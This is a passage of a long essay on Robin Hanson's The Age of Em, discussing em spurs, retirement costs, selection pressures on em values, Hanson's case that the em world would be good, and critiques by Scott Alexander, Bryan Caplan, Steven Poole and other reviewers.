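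Ems could also use spurs to keep secrets. One em might want to convince another that it has a good reason for a decision, without revealing the reason. Each makes a spur, and the two spurs go into a sealed virtual room. The first em's spur explains the reason to the second em's spur, which sends out a single yes or no before both spurs end. The second em learns only whether it would have agreed. Police could use spurs to search private files and report only violations of the law.

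When a spur ends, its original and clan carry on. Ems would have much more to fear from mind theft, in which someone steals a copy of an em and runs it without permission. A thief could enslave or torture the copy, learn its secrets, or make as many more copies as the hardware allowed. The clan would also lose business to the stolen copies, whose wages would go to the thief. Hanson expects mind theft to cause great moral outrage and to attract charity.

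Selection explains this fear less neatly. A mind that is easy to steal might end up with more copies than one that guards itself well, and Hanson expects a few ems to let anyone copy and run them. But investors would hesitate to train a mind that others could soon run for free. Ems would also be terrified, as most people would be, of having a copy in a torturer's hands.

### Long careers and slow retirement

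At any one time most ems are spurs, which last only hours, but more than half of all em experience can still belong to long-lived ems. As an invented example, suppose a long-lived em keeps two spurs running throughout its twelve-hour workday, and each spur lasts an hour. During work, two out of three of these ems are spurs. If the long-lived em works 300 days a year for a century, it makes 720,000 spurs. Together they experience about 82 years, while the long-lived em experiences 100.

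Hanson expects such careers to end within a few subjective centuries, as an em becomes too inflexible to compete with younger ones. It could then retire and run at a slower speed.

Alexander works out how little money this would take. Suppose it costs $100 a year to run an em at ordinary human speed, and the em has saved only $10. At a thousandth of that speed it costs 10 cents a year. If the savings earn 1% a year, they bring in exactly 10 cents, so the em can keep running indefinitely. In general, the speed it can afford is

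speed = (savings × interest rate) / yearly cost at full speed = ($10 × 0.01) / $100 = 1/1,000.

A retiree at this speed experiences about one week every twenty calendar years. Alexander adds that copies could pool their savings and have all but one end. A thousand copies with $10 each would have $10,000, which earns $100 a year and pays for one em at full speed. That em would have as much experience in total as all thousand would if they retired at a thousandth of full speed.

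An interest rate of 1% is very low for an economy that doubles every month. If savings earned 100% a year and running costs didn't change, the same $10 would pay for a tenth of full speed. The bigger danger to a slow retiree is a war or collapse that ends the em era. If the era lasts two calendar years, an em running at a thousandth of human speed experiences about seventeen and a half hours of it, so the end of the era could kill the retiree before its first day of retirement was over. Hanson accepts that how long retirees live depends mainly on how stable em civilization is.

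### How directly the predictions follow from selection

One way to grade these predictions is to ask what a clan would lose if its members lacked the value in question.

| Predicted value | What a clan without it would lose | Support from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting life as a spur | Most short tasks, where its costs would be two or three times as high | Strong |
| Willingness to work long hours | Most jobs; an eight-hour day costs 50% more per working hour than a twelve-hour day | Strong |
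| Enjoying the work | Some effort, and some members' consent to more copying | Fairly strong, unless fear or mind tweaks work as well |
| Conscientiousness and calm | Output, where the trait itself improves the work | Moderate |
| Trust in the clan | Cheap loans, shared insurance and bargaining power | Moderate; clans could also get these through good rules |
| Fear of mind theft | Investment in training, though theft might spread its copies | Mixed; ordinary human fears are a better reason |
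| Religion and respect for hierarchy | Possibly nothing | Weak; depends mostly on the farmer theory |
| Relaxed attitudes to sex | Probably nothing | Weak |

Caplan thinks selection would go much further than Hanson allows. His robot-like ems would be "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", and he once said that at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong if employers copied such people and treated them as slaves. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan picked 23 quotations and lowered his estimate to 80%. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson set aside four of them because Caplan had misread the text, quarrelled over a word or couldn't judge the claim. Caplan had accepted seven of the other 19 and disagreed with 12, so by his own marks the book was 63% wrong. Six of those 12 disagreements came from Caplan's view that ems would literally be like robots, with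 no real personality and no disagreements among themselves. Without those six, the figure falls to 31%.

Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like the workers Caplan describes, and asked him for research showing otherwise. Hanson has the better case on present evidence, at least for jobs that need initiative or judgment. But that evidence comes from people who can quit and have many employers to choose from, so it doesn't show whom an employer would pick from seven billion people if it could copy one of them a million times. In 1994, Hanson himself expected investors to look for "pliable values", which are fairly close to what Caplan describes.

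## Hanson's case that the em world would be good

Selection may explain why ems would accept their lives, but it doesn't settle whether their world would be good. Hanson turns to that question near the end of the book, in the chapter *Choices*. His assessment is for people who care about the em era for its own sake. He sets aside readers who care little about anything beyond the near future. He also sets aside those who care mainly about the very distant future, because for them the em era matters only through its effect on later eras, a subject he leaves out of the book.

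### Warm, moral and numerous

Hanson takes one of his two standards from a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues, who looked at how people evaluate possible societies of the year 2050. Participants cared most about benevolence, meaning whether future people would be honest, sincere, warm, caring and friendly. They gave some weight to self-discipline, humility, respect for tradition, equality, meaning in life and the environment. They gave very little weight to wealth, poverty, freedom, pleasure, crime, disease or scientific progress.

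This standard gives little weight to low wages and a great deal to personality. Hanson expects ems to be more honest, agreeable and cooperative than people today. He also thinks they would be more grateful to exist, because most of them would remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for. In his chapter summaries on the book's website, he concludes that the em world does well on warmth and morality.

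His own forecast is more mixed than that. He also expects ems to flatter their bosses and large clans to discriminate against less common ones. He expects ems to feel grateful to biological humans but not to respect them. An em that turns down a bribe because its employer may be testing it is reliable, but probably not sincere in the way people hope for.

Hanson's explanation of the survey results also gives a reason to trust them less. He thinks people consider the far future abstractly, and that abstract thinking serves partly to make a good impression on others. Someone who hopes for kind descendants shows respect for ordinary social norms. If people answer for that reason, their answers may not reflect what they would care about when choosing a future they had to live in.

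The other standard is utilitarian and counts how many creatures consider their own lives worth living. Hanson relies on the size of the em population and on evidence that productive people today tend to be happier, and he expects that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em." He has debated the researcher Stuart Armstrong on the separate question of whether lives like the ems' are worth adding to the world.

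Readers may think a trillion people living within a year or two make a poor civilization, even if each of them is content. Hanson discussed a similar reaction in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog. He compared two civilizations that each contain a trillion people in total. People tend to see the one that has 100,000 members at a time and lasts for ages as noble and sustainable, and the one that lasts ten generations as crude and selfish. He was explaining how ems might feel about having many copies at once, but the comparison also applies to the whole em era. If a life's value doesn't depend on how many others are alive at the same time, the lives in the two civilizations are equally valuable. There are still other reasons to prefer the longer one, because it has ten million generations in which to learn and create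 things, and it has shown that it can survive.

### Poverty without hunger

Hanson argues that near-subsistence incomes, which sound dreadful to people in rich countries, have been normal for almost all animals, for almost all humans until about 200 years ago, and for a billion people today. In the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters, he says that 50 to 100 billion people were born between the start of farming and 1750, and about 20 billion since. If poverty alone made a life not worth living, most human lives so far would not have been worth living. Hanson thinks it is incorrect to describe ordinary forager and farmer lives as "horrific hells", but he adds that people shouldn't overlook how good it is to be rich.

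He also argues that an em's poverty would be much more comfortable than a poor farmer's. A poor farmer might go hungry because food took so much labor to produce. An em's main expense would be the hardware that runs its mind, and it could live in a beautiful virtual city without hunger, cold, illness, dirt or pain. In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, Hanson added that most people in history were poor, and that having a low wage "is just not like being a slave".

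Another participant in that discussion thought that once ems are free of hunger and sickness, luxury would bring limited further pleasure, and that ems who care about it may lose their jobs to ems who think only about work. The reply was that a workplace can be luxurious without being distracting. That seems right, but even if competition permits comfort, ems may not have much time to enjoy it.

Caplan raised a more serious problem when he asked, in questions that Hanson quoted on Overcoming Bias, why the ems' creators wouldn't use the threat of hunger, pain or sudden death to make them work. Whoever controls an em's hardware could presumably make it feel hungry at any time, whereas a farmer's hunger depended on the harvest. So em poverty is comfortable only if Hanson is right in predicting that willing workers outperform frightened ones, or if laws protect ems from their owners. Hanson's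 evidence for his prediction comes from productive people today, who can leave a cruel employer.

### Moral change as adaptation

Even a comfortable em world would offend many readers, because ems would accept more hierarchy and work and be less troubled by ending a copy. Hanson prepares for this reaction from the first page of the book, where he quotes Herodotus on how everyone believes their own customs are the best. He thinks new attitudes come less from moral progress than people suppose, and more from adapting to new conditions. Modern readers are shocked by their ancestors' attitudes to slavery, marriage and war, and descendants who adapt to other conditions will often seem to be doing wrong too.

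His evidence is that values vary with circumstances. Community-minded values are more common where people grow more rice, where there is more disease, and where farming began earlier. One possible reason for the link with rice is that growing it takes more cooperation. Over the last two centuries, as incomes rose, words and phrases like "duties" and "I must" became less common in books, while "rights" and "I want" became more common.

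Hanson says that foragers who lived near farmers often strongly criticized the farmers' way of life, and farmers later criticized industrial society. He expects people today to feel much the same about ems.

In the interview with Fitch, Hanson imagined telling farmers that industry was coming. The farmers ask how to save their "farming children", who will lose their wealth, their status and their place at the center of events. They are right to expect this, since farmers no longer run the world. But parents who didn't insist that their descendants be farmers could send their children to the city to learn the new ways. Hanson thinks people now could similarly want their children to become ems.

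This is a good reason to suspect values that people hold only because they are convenient, but it doesn't show that all such values are arbitrary. If wealth made it easier to condemn slavery, it may have done so by removing a motive for ignoring that slavery had always been wrong. The suspicion applies equally to ems, who prize work because clans that didn't would have disappeared, just as modern people may prize leisure because they can afford it.

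### The dreamtime

Hanson also argues that the world readers would like to preserve can't last. He named this idea in *This is the Dream Time* (2009), a blog essay whose title borrows a term for the creation-era stories of Aboriginal Australians. He wrote that people in rich countries can act on false beliefs and unusual values because their wealth softens the consequences. His clearest example is that they have far fewer children than they could support. In the book he calls such behavior maladaptive, meaning that it leaves fewer descendants in the long run, so evolution will tend to remove it.

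The argument's first step is that wealth can't grow forever. If income doubled every century, a million years would bring 10,000 doublings, which multiply income by about 10^3000, but our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. The second step is that population can catch up with whatever wealth there is. Hutterites and Mormons, the essay's examples, grow much faster than the societies around them. A hypothetical group of 50,000 people that doubled every 25 years would outnumber today's world population in under 450 years. Unless strong central controls prevent it, the fastest-growing groups come to dominate and incomes fall back toward subsistence.

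Hanson thinks weak controls may be useless. In the book he notes that limits on reproduction favor whoever is best at evading them, and that granting reproduction rights in proportion to political power favors whoever is best at gaining power. One reader of the essay was less pessimistic and suggested that rulers might restrict reproduction wherever it caused them trouble, and that other regions might contain creatures with no urge to reproduce.

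If Hanson is right, it is unfair to compare the em world with a permanent version of today's rich countries, as people often do, because poverty would return even if nobody built an em. But without ems, prosperity might last for centuries or much longer before population growth or physical limits ended it. In the em world, prosperity would stop being the normal condition of minds on Earth within a few years, though biological humans who owned assets could stay rich.

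It also doesn't follow that people should welcome the end of the dreamtime. Hanson says in the book that there is "no guarantee that adaptive behaviors are good for the world", and that they could leave life as a whole worse off. He recognizes that some people accept that their values will eventually be removed by evolution but still want to act on them in the meantime. In the essay he suggests that choices made during the dreamtime could permanently change what later generations can do. If so, people who dislike the adaptive future would have an unusually good reason to resist it now.

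Hanson does make one plainly favorable judgment in the essay, that distant descendants living near subsistence "will be basically happy", but he doesn't argue for it there. He has kept using the idea since. In a 2025 interview for The Generalist's *Modern Meditations*, he connects it with cultural drift and notes that it is historically unusual for the whole world to share so much of one culture.

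### Parents who disown their children

More than 150 people commented on drafts of the book, and in the chapter *Finale* Hanson says the most common complaint, counting those who declined to read it, was probably "who cares?" Many people couldn't see why they should want to know about anyone other than themselves, their children and their grandchildren. By calling ems descendants, Hanson asks readers to feel for ems some of what they feel for their own family.

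Hanson had developed the comparison before the book came out, in his blog post *On Disowning Descendants*. Parents sometimes disown a child who betrays their deepest values. Hanson says they should study the child's life first, though he doesn't say that disowning a child is always wrong. His examples are a child who refuses to fight in a war for their nation and one who works for a cigarette manufacturer. The parents should ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is really one of their core values, or an opinion they once adopted in support of something deeper. They might find that they valued courage most, and that refusing to fight took a good deal of courage.

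Someone appalled by spurs could examine that reaction in the same way. They might object to the ending of any conscious mind, or to the loss of what death usually destroys, such as a person's memories, friendships and plans, nearly all of which the spur's original still has. These objections lead to different verdicts on the em world, and a reader may not know which objection they hold until they think about how spurs live.

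Hanson acknowledges the limits of this argument. He writes that some people might prefer to continue the industrial era even if the next era would contain far more creatures who consider their lives worth living and would be far better at preventing the extinction of civilization. He allows that fighting such a future may keep these people true to their core values. If they still want to disown their descendants after studying them closely, he "cannot confidently say" they are wrong. He ends the book by asking readers to try hard to see the em world from its residents' point of view before rejecting it.

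### What past disapproval can show

Foragers may have been right to despise farming. By Hanson's account, farmers were sicker than foragers, had less leisure, and did harder and more tedious work, and their societies treated wives and slaves as property. A forager who foresaw all this and was horrified would not obviously have been wrong about farming. This weakens an argument that many people would make, though Hanson does not go this far, that people today are probably wrong to despise the em world because foragers were wrong to despise farming and farmers were wrong to despise industry.

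Farming eventually led to industry, which made people rich, but that benefited much later generations, and Hanson doesn't know what would follow the ems. Farming also allowed far more people to exist. Treating that as a benefit relies on the utilitarian count again, so it isn't independent evidence that the foragers misjudged farming.

Most people who now think the foragers were wrong are descended from farmers. Hanson says that each era has felt superior to earlier ones, and he expects the next era to feel superior to ours. Its members' approval would be weak evidence that the change was an improvement, since almost any society that lasts will teach its members to approve of it. If values are mostly adaptations, as he says, the people whose way of life prevailed are no more reliable as judges of the change than those who lost out.

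Past moral improvement is an equally uncertain guide. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* rejects the argument that moral progress so far is a reason to expect people in the future to come to want what is actually good. Two or three great transitions are too few to support much confidence either way.

The em transition would also differ from earlier ones in who would have descendants in the new era. Many foragers took up farming, and a farmer's children could find work in a factory. Hanson says that the gains from each past transition were shared more widely than those from the one before, and that the em transition would break this pattern. Almost no parent could expect a child to found one of the thousand leading clans. For nearly everyone, ems would be descendants only in the sense that they come from the same species and culture.

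Disowning a child also differs from rejecting the em world because the child already exists and may need its parents. People who decide against creating ems don't abandon anyone. They could be giving up something valuable, so Hanson's advice to look closely before judging still applies, but they don't owe a possible society the loyalty they may owe a son or daughter.

### Facts, values and a score of five

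In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asks readers to judge *The Age of Em* mainly on the scope and accuracy of its predictions, and not much on how they value the scenario. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that he claims less expertise about how valuable the em civilization would be, and that people have good reason to worry about what such a change would take away as well as what it would bring. When Fitch asked him for a persuasive case for welcoming the em future, he declined. He compared himself to a traveler who returns from a strange country and can't expect to make people love it more than their own. He hoped at most that they might find it less bad than they had thought.

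Hanson's sympathies show in places. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview for a Scientific American blog, he told John Horgan that he had come to see more virtue in a farmer-like conservatism, in which people try to change themselves to compete. Liberals, by contrast, try to adapt the universe to human nature. He said that global coordination is hard, so competition will continue for a long time and "those who won't adapt to compete must decline." This is mostly a prediction, but he offered it as a reason to think better of conservative values.

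Hanson came closest to an overall verdict when Caplan questioned him. In an Econlib post (2016), Caplan asked him to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): Earth today, the age of em as the book describes it, and the age of em if it ends in human extinction within a calendar year. Hanson repeated that he was an expert on facts, not values. He then took the questions to be about the value of the entire future, with 0 as the worst case and 10 as the best.

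| Future | Hanson's score |
|---|---|
| Humans never develop ems or any other AI, and eventually die out naturally | 2 |
| Civilization reaches the em stage | 5 |
| Civilization reaches the em stage, and biological humans are extinct a year later | 4.9 |

Hanson says he gave the em world a 5 because a civilization that reaches the em stage has a decent chance of continuing further. Its three-point lead over a world without AI therefore comes largely from what might happen after the ems, which his assessment in the book left out. Someone could think em lives miserable and still accept his scores, if those lives made a long and good future likely enough. Hanson gives little reason to expect such a future. He expects the em era to last only a year or two, and he thinks its big cities might bring fewer small wars but more big ones.

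Caplan was appalled that human extinction would lower Hanson's rating of the future only from 5 to 4.9. Hanson replied in a comment on Econlib (2016) that he wasn't indifferent to human extinction. He argued that the total value of the future is huge, so a drop from 5 to 4.9 is "a HUGE harm".

This is a fair answer to the charge of indifference, but the size of the total doesn't affect how he ranks the options. Suppose one policy gives a 50% chance of reaching the em stage with biological humans safe, and otherwise leads to a future without AI. Its average score is 3.5. Another policy raises the chance to 52% but guarantees that biological humans die out if ems arrive. Its average is 0.52 × 4.9 + 0.48 × 2, or about 3.51, so by Hanson's numbers it is slightly better. He gave those numbers in a blog comment and may not have meant anyone to calculate with them, but they imply that a slightly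 better chance of reaching the em stage can outweigh the survival of every biological human.

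## Scott Alexander and other reviewers: the charge that it discards human values

The fullest objection to Hanson's calm about the em world came from Scott Alexander, whose *Book review* appeared on Slate Star Codex in May 2016. Alexander recommended the book, wrote about 9,000 words on it, and began with a note saying he had really liked it. He doubted that ems would arrive before other AI, but he mostly accepted Hanson's account of what would happen if they did. He questioned why anyone should feel comfortable about it. Hanson offered to debate him, but Alexander declined, mostly because he hates debating in real time, so the two argued through blog posts.

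Alexander accepts Hanson's claims that ems would live in comfort, with hardly any petty crime or unemployment, and that most of them would like their work. He also agrees that our ancestors would have found the present as horrifying as some of us find the em world. But he doesn't think these facts are enough to make the em world good.

### Happiness by selection

Alexander points out that the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also has low crime, plenty of food and full employment. Its government breeds people for particular jobs, conditions them to like those jobs, and gives them a drug for any remaining unhappiness. Most readers are appalled anyway. If they are right to be, people value more than security and contentment, and Hanson can't defend the em world just by showing that it provides both.

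It helps Hanson's case that em employers would mostly look for people who are already content, whereas the government in Huxley's novel conditions people from birth to be content.

But selection makes the ems' contentment weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a thousand people try a job with very long hours, 999 of them hate it, and the employer makes a million copies of the one who loves it. In a survey, all million workers would say they love their job. The survey would be accurate, and the workers might have good lives. But almost any job would get the same result if one person in a thousand could love it. The survey would show that these workers are happy, but not whether it is good for minds like theirs to replace nearly every other kind.

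Alexander admits that his objection is hard to make on utilitarian grounds. If everyone is really happy to work eighteen hours a day for life, the em world comes out ahead when judged by happiness alone. (Eighteen hours is his figure; Hanson expects about twelve.) His objection therefore only works if something besides happiness matters. He never gives a full list, but he mentions biological bodies, children, leisure, and thoughts that drift from the task at hand.

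### Approving the future in advance

Alexander finds it infuriating when people reply that values always change and that it is narrow-minded to object. As he describes it, they say that their ancestors were wrong to oppose racial equality and secularism, that they themselves are wiser, and that they therefore approve in advance of whatever their descendants come to value.

Alexander thinks they can say this only because they imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science fiction story set in a fairly standard future of starships and plenty, except that rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as ignorant bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for imagining it. Alexander argues that someone who really accepted all future values would have to accept that society's values too. Value drift is worth worrying about only when the new values violate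 the old ones.

Alexander credits Hanson with describing a future that would upset even people who say value drift doesn't bother them, but he is less sure that Hanson deserves credit for not being upset by it himself.

The point also affects one of Hanson's arguments for being patient with the ems, which is that each era has shocked people from the one before. The society in the science fiction story would have shocked them too, and nobody thinks that counts in its favor. Past shocks are a good reason to re-examine one's first reaction, but they don't show whether a future is good or bad. Hanson's case therefore has to rest on what he says about the ems themselves, such as their warmth, their numbers and their satisfaction with their lives.

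### Defending values one knows to be local

Finally, Alexander accepts, for the sake of argument, that modern values are local habits. He asks whether people may still call these provincial, arbitrary values their own and say they will make any sacrifice to defend them. He calls this the "Lovecraftian argument", after the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, whose characters discover that the universe is indifferent to them.

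This is partly right. Parents who learn that their love for their children evolved don't usually love them less. Similarly, someone could accept Hanson's whole theory of where the taste for leisure and variety came from and still care about both.

Anyone can use this argument, whatever their values. A slaveholder could have called his values provincial and fought for them, and an em could defend a life of work in the same way. The argument may entitle people who already hold modern values to resist the em world before it exists, but it gives an undecided reader no reason to join them. Alexander presumably knows this, since he calls the values arbitrary.

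Hanson is closer to agreeing here than one might expect, since he doesn't claim that people who still reject the em future after a close look are wrong. One reviewer has probably looked closely enough, having worked out how one of a million copies of Elon Musk would ask out one of a million copies of Taylor Swift.

### The Ascended Economy

Alexander then describes the Ascended Economy, which he considers even worse. He takes the idea from the philosopher Nick Land, though he warns that he may be misreading Land. In an Ascended Economy, firms serve only other firms, and the economy keeps growing, but not for anyone's benefit.

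Alexander begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, and the chief executive wants a yacht. Eventually a mother buys one of the cars and drives her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but the people involved all want something besides profit.

The company then replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a program that searches for better designs, and its chief executive with an algorithm. Each change raises profits. Next, banks that lend money only to increase their own value replace the human shareholders. The mother disappears too, and the batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between factories. If the same thing happened everywhere, the economy could still open mines, build railways and perhaps colonize other planets, and by today's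 measures it would be growing very well. Alexander calls it "utterly pointless", and compares it to a strategy game in which the player gathers resources to build weapons to conquer territory that has more resources. He says Land doesn't regard this outcome as a dystopia.

Alexander thinks the em world is an early stage of this process. It replaces workers with ems rather than robots, and ems are people who have lost part of their humanity, including their biological bodies and the normal desire and ability to have children. He places ems who get some leisure partway between today's world and the Ascended Economy, and ems who get none closer to the Ascended Economy.

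Alexander expects ems to keep moving in that direction. He notes that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexual desire, and he expects ems to adopt a mind tweak with the same effect almost as soon as their era begins. Once employers can also keep ems focused with simulated stimulants and control what they find rewarding, he sees "almost no interesting difference" between an em world and an Ascended Economy.

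Alexander complains that ems as Hanson describes them have already lost something important. He also predicts that they would go on to lose nearly everything else, but this prediction depends on what employers would gain from altering them.

The first complaint fits the battery story less well than Alexander suggests. The battery economy becomes pointless when nobody is left for it to serve, whereas the em economy has perhaps trillions of people in it. Most of what ems produce keeps ems running, but peasants once grew grain that mostly kept peasants alive, and their villages weren't pointless, because their lives mattered. Whether an em economy has a point likewise depends on whether the ems' lives have value, which can't be determined by tracing who sells what to whom.

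### Who the customers would be

Many readers questioned the idea, and two days later Alexander agreed that he had probably gone too far. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a second post on Slate Star Codex, he argues that humans should remain the final customers unless something goes wrong. The first companies have to sell to humans because there are no other buyers. The next ones sell to companies that sell to humans, and so on. Similarly, one company may own another, but the chain of ownership should end with a human investor.

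Alexander could think of a few ways this might fail, including a closed loop that forms by accident. Suppose one company makes mining robots from steel, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, the two could keep expanding forever without a human customer. Alexander notes that this would only have to happen once, though he doesn't know whether such a loop could support itself in a real economy.

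A long supply chain could also drift away from what people want. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human, and each layer slightly misjudges what the next one needs, the mine may end up doing something no human would ask for. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each layer's work is 99% in line with what the next one needs and the errors compound, only about 37% of the original purpose survives a hundred layers. Alexander's real example is a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit tiny delays in signals between the two markets. He isn't sure which human need that would serve.

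People might also create nonhuman customers on purpose. A rich philanthropist could set up an automated charity that pays for mathematical research forever. But such a charity would influence the economy only in proportion to its money, so human wants would still dominate.

The economy might instead become absurdly large for the number of people it serves. Alexander imagines it spreading across the galaxy while a few billion humans struggle to think of things to buy, such as glacier water from Pluto. He thinks that wouldn't be so bad, at least for a while. He worries more that companies run entirely by algorithms would pursue profit with no scruples except those programmed into them, and would be very hard for governments to regulate.

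Much of this applies to ems as well. Biological humans would own a good deal at the start, and Alexander writes that what they spend on a cheeseburger could keep thousands of ems in luxury for life. His review ends more mildly than its middle sections. He writes that one could, with some effort to suppress one's horror, call the Ascended Economy morally neutral, because its workers would either have no conscious thoughts or be permanently content. Humans could live off their investments in enclaves, rather like the Amish. He considers this slightly worse than a future with AI that is friendly to humans, but much better than "we have any right to expect".

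This makes the far end of his line oddly tolerable. If the workers there have no minds, they can't be harmed, and only the humans in their enclaves matter. Ems with human minds are harder to dismiss, and their world could be much better or much worse than the Ascended Economy, depending on what their lives are like.

### Hanson's reply about leisure

In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson placed Alexander on the forager side. He thought Alexander shared the foragers' preference for leisure so strongly that he couldn't see people focused on their work as human, conscious or morally valuable.

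Hanson found this ironic, because Alexander was one of the most productive people he knew. Alexander had a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and also wrote long, careful essays on many subjects, so Hanson couldn't see where he found much time for leisure. Hanson thought an em economy would want many copies of Alexander, "pretty much just as he is", yet by Alexander's standard only his few hours of rest would have value. Hanson added that most of the people we admire are workaholics, so he couldn't believe that most of us would find no value in ems who resemble them.

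This answers part of the charge well. Anyone who thinks a life absorbed in work must be empty has to explain why we so often admire surgeons and composers who think about little else. If typical ems are like them, their long hours aren't enough to condemn their world. Alexander places ems with less leisure closer to a pointless economy on his line, which makes free time sound like the main thing that gives a life value.

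But his harshest remarks were about heavily altered ems, who can't think about anything except the task in front of them. The workaholics we admire can think about other things, change their minds about what to work on, and sometimes quit.

Alexander's own case also helps Hanson less than it first appears to. His hospital job did not require him to write 9,000 words about ems. An employer who copied him for his skill as a psychiatrist would also copy his urge to spend his evenings on something else, and would have to decide whether to pay for that time. Hanson could answer that the same curiosity makes Alexander a better psychiatrist, or that readers would pay for the essays. Either might be true, but then the essays would survive only because someone finds them profitable.

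In *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson had estimated how much free time competition might leave ems. In the United States today, workers at the 90th percentile of productivity are about twice as productive as those at the 10th, and in developing countries about five times. He guessed that among ems the ratio would shrink to 1.1 or 1.2. An em that is 1.2 times as productive as a rival can do the rival's twelve hours of work in ten. Hanson thought the typical em might get roughly two extra hours a day to spend as it likes, and he expected most of that time to go on competing for status, perhaps at work. That is more leisure than Alexander fears, but it would leave little time for a hobby like writing long essays.

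People can also admire some workaholics without wanting nearly everyone to be one, just as they admire Olympic gymnasts without wanting everyone to be a gymnast. Alexander is troubled partly by how much of human life would disappear when employers fill the world with copies of a few exceptional workers, and the virtues of those workers don't make up for the missing people.

Not everything on his list is a forager value, either. Farmers cared about having children at least as much as foragers did, so someone with thoroughly farmer-like values could be just as disturbed by a world where almost nobody raises a family.

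Hanson also argues that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. Breaks make people more productive, wandering minds notice problems and opportunities, and love and office politics help people form relationships. If employers would lose money by removing these traits, most ems would stay some distance from the far end of Alexander's line. This is Hanson's best reply to the forecast, but it doesn't address the comparison with *Brave New World* or whether people may defend values they know to be local.

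Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, defended the em scenario by arguing that worries like Alexander's apply to almost any future in which no central power can firmly control how minds evolve. He thinks people sometimes use these worries as an excuse to oppose ems in particular. Biological evolution could lead to the same losses without ems, only more slowly. A single AI in charge of everything would still have to reconcile evolution with the wish to preserve human values.

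McCluskey is right that stopping ems wouldn't remove the problem. But the difference in speed matters a lot, because people would have many generations to notice and respond to a slow biological change, while the em era might begin and end within two calendar years.

### Other dark verdicts

Steven Poole reviewed the book for the Guardian in June 2016 as its book of the day. Hanson's *Guardian on Age of Em* quotes him as calling its future "quite horrific for everyone involved" and its setting a "hellish cyberworld". Poole wrote that if someone announced a plan to upload his mind into a robot and then destroy his body, he would take it as a threat of murder. He thought the first ems might well react the same way, since they would have ordinary human minds, and then many of the social changes in the book wouldn't happen.

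Hanson replied that not everyone needs to share Poole's feelings. Even if only a few people were willing to undergo a destructive scan, they could fill the em world, and each would earn trillions. This defends the forecast well. It also weakens Poole's verdict, because a world of willing volunteers may not be horrific for them, even if it looks horrific to him.

Poole also found the book misanthropic because Hanson describes people today as maladapted. Hanson asked how that could count as hating anyone, since he uses "maladapted" to talk about what evolution will sustain. A commenter on the post agreed that people too often take "maladaptive" to mean undesirable, but said they still wouldn't want to live in a society always pressing against Malthusian limits.

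Finally, Poole wondered why Hanson, who has arranged for his body to be frozen when he dies, would want to wake up in such a gloomy future. Hanson answered that he doesn't now see the em world as appalling, and would be "quite disappointed" if a closer look changed his mind. He said he didn't mind people disliking the em world if they understood it, but thought Poole had let his dislike of that world turn into dislike of the analysis.

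Nikola Danaylov, who interviews futurists for his Singularity Weblog, called *The Age of Em* the "best worst book" he had read in a long time. He liked Hanson and admired his writing but saw the book as an "efficiency utopia". In his summary, ems live to work, citizenship and votes are for sale, leisure is taxed, and humanity has either starved or become a tool of its own tools. He argues that technology and economics are means of getting what people want, and objects that Hanson uses them to decide what is worth wanting.

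This is unfair as a description of Hanson's aims. He predicts efficient arrangements because he expects competition to favor them, and he repeatedly says he isn't advocating the result. But Danaylov and Alexander both noticed some advocacy in the book. Alexander calls it partly a manifesto because Hanson often assumes that a more competitive future will adopt the best institutions, then describes institutions he already favors. One of these is the prediction market, where people bet on future events and the prices show what they collectively expect. Hanson has promoted such markets for decades. Alexander also thinks the assumption is a risky basis for forecasting. He attributes the engineer John Watkins's 1900 prediction that English would drop the letters C, X and Q to the same kind of reasoning.

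Ariel Conn was more hopeful in a review for the Future of Life Institute, *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016). Conn also thought of *Brave New World* but drew nearly the opposite lesson. Much of what Huxley feared has become ordinary, including mass consumption, drugs that make people happy, freer attitudes to sex and mindless entertainment, yet most people would choose life today over life in the 1930s. Conn expects attitudes to ems to shift similarly.

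The comparison proves less than Conn suggests. People who prefer the present to the 1930s may be thinking of antibiotics and higher incomes, and might be glad to have those without the mindless entertainment. But Conn looks beyond future approval, asking whether people want this future now, and whether they can choose a different one or are only following a path they can't leave. Conn recommends the book because Hanson offers his forecast as a baseline, showing what is likely if nobody intervenes, so that people can work out what to change.

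### Friendlier and more neutral reviews

Reviewers who found the em world horrific were only part of the book's audience. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, on Hanson's university website, lists well over a hundred entries about *The Age of Em*, including best books of 2016 lists by the economist Tyler Cowen and the radio program Science Friday.

Many early reviewers had few objections to the em world's values. McCluskey thought most ems would be comfortable, and suggested that one could just as well call them rich people with high living expenses. The blogger Neerav Kingsland valued the book as a survey of what researchers know about human beings. Peter St Onge expected em wages to be about ten billion times subsistence, because the ems' world would cost so little to build and maintain. Hanson thought St Onge failed to imagine how little an extra worker would add to output.

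Anders Sandberg predicted in his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* that the book would become a classic, partly because there is so much in it to disagree with. But he took seriously Alexander's worry about an Ascended Economy, which he thought could be more terrifying than a world of poor ems. He connected it with Nick Bostrom's scenarios in which whatever gives humanity its value disappears, and added that nobody yet has good tools for analyzing such futures.

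Other reviewers doubted the forecast more than its morality. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, enjoyed the book but agreed with Cowen that its future won't happen. He wrote in Washington Monthly that new social arrangements evolve haltingly and in unexpected ways, so there is little reason to expect a rapid move to the most efficient ones. He also found no consistent answer in the book to whether ems are free agents or slaves. He thought the novelist Hannu Rajaniemi had imagined a more likely kind of world, in which the techniques that create emulated minds are also used to reshape and break them, and hierarchies of exploitation spread across the solar system. If Farrell is right, ems would live in a harsher world than the one Alexander and Hanson are judging.

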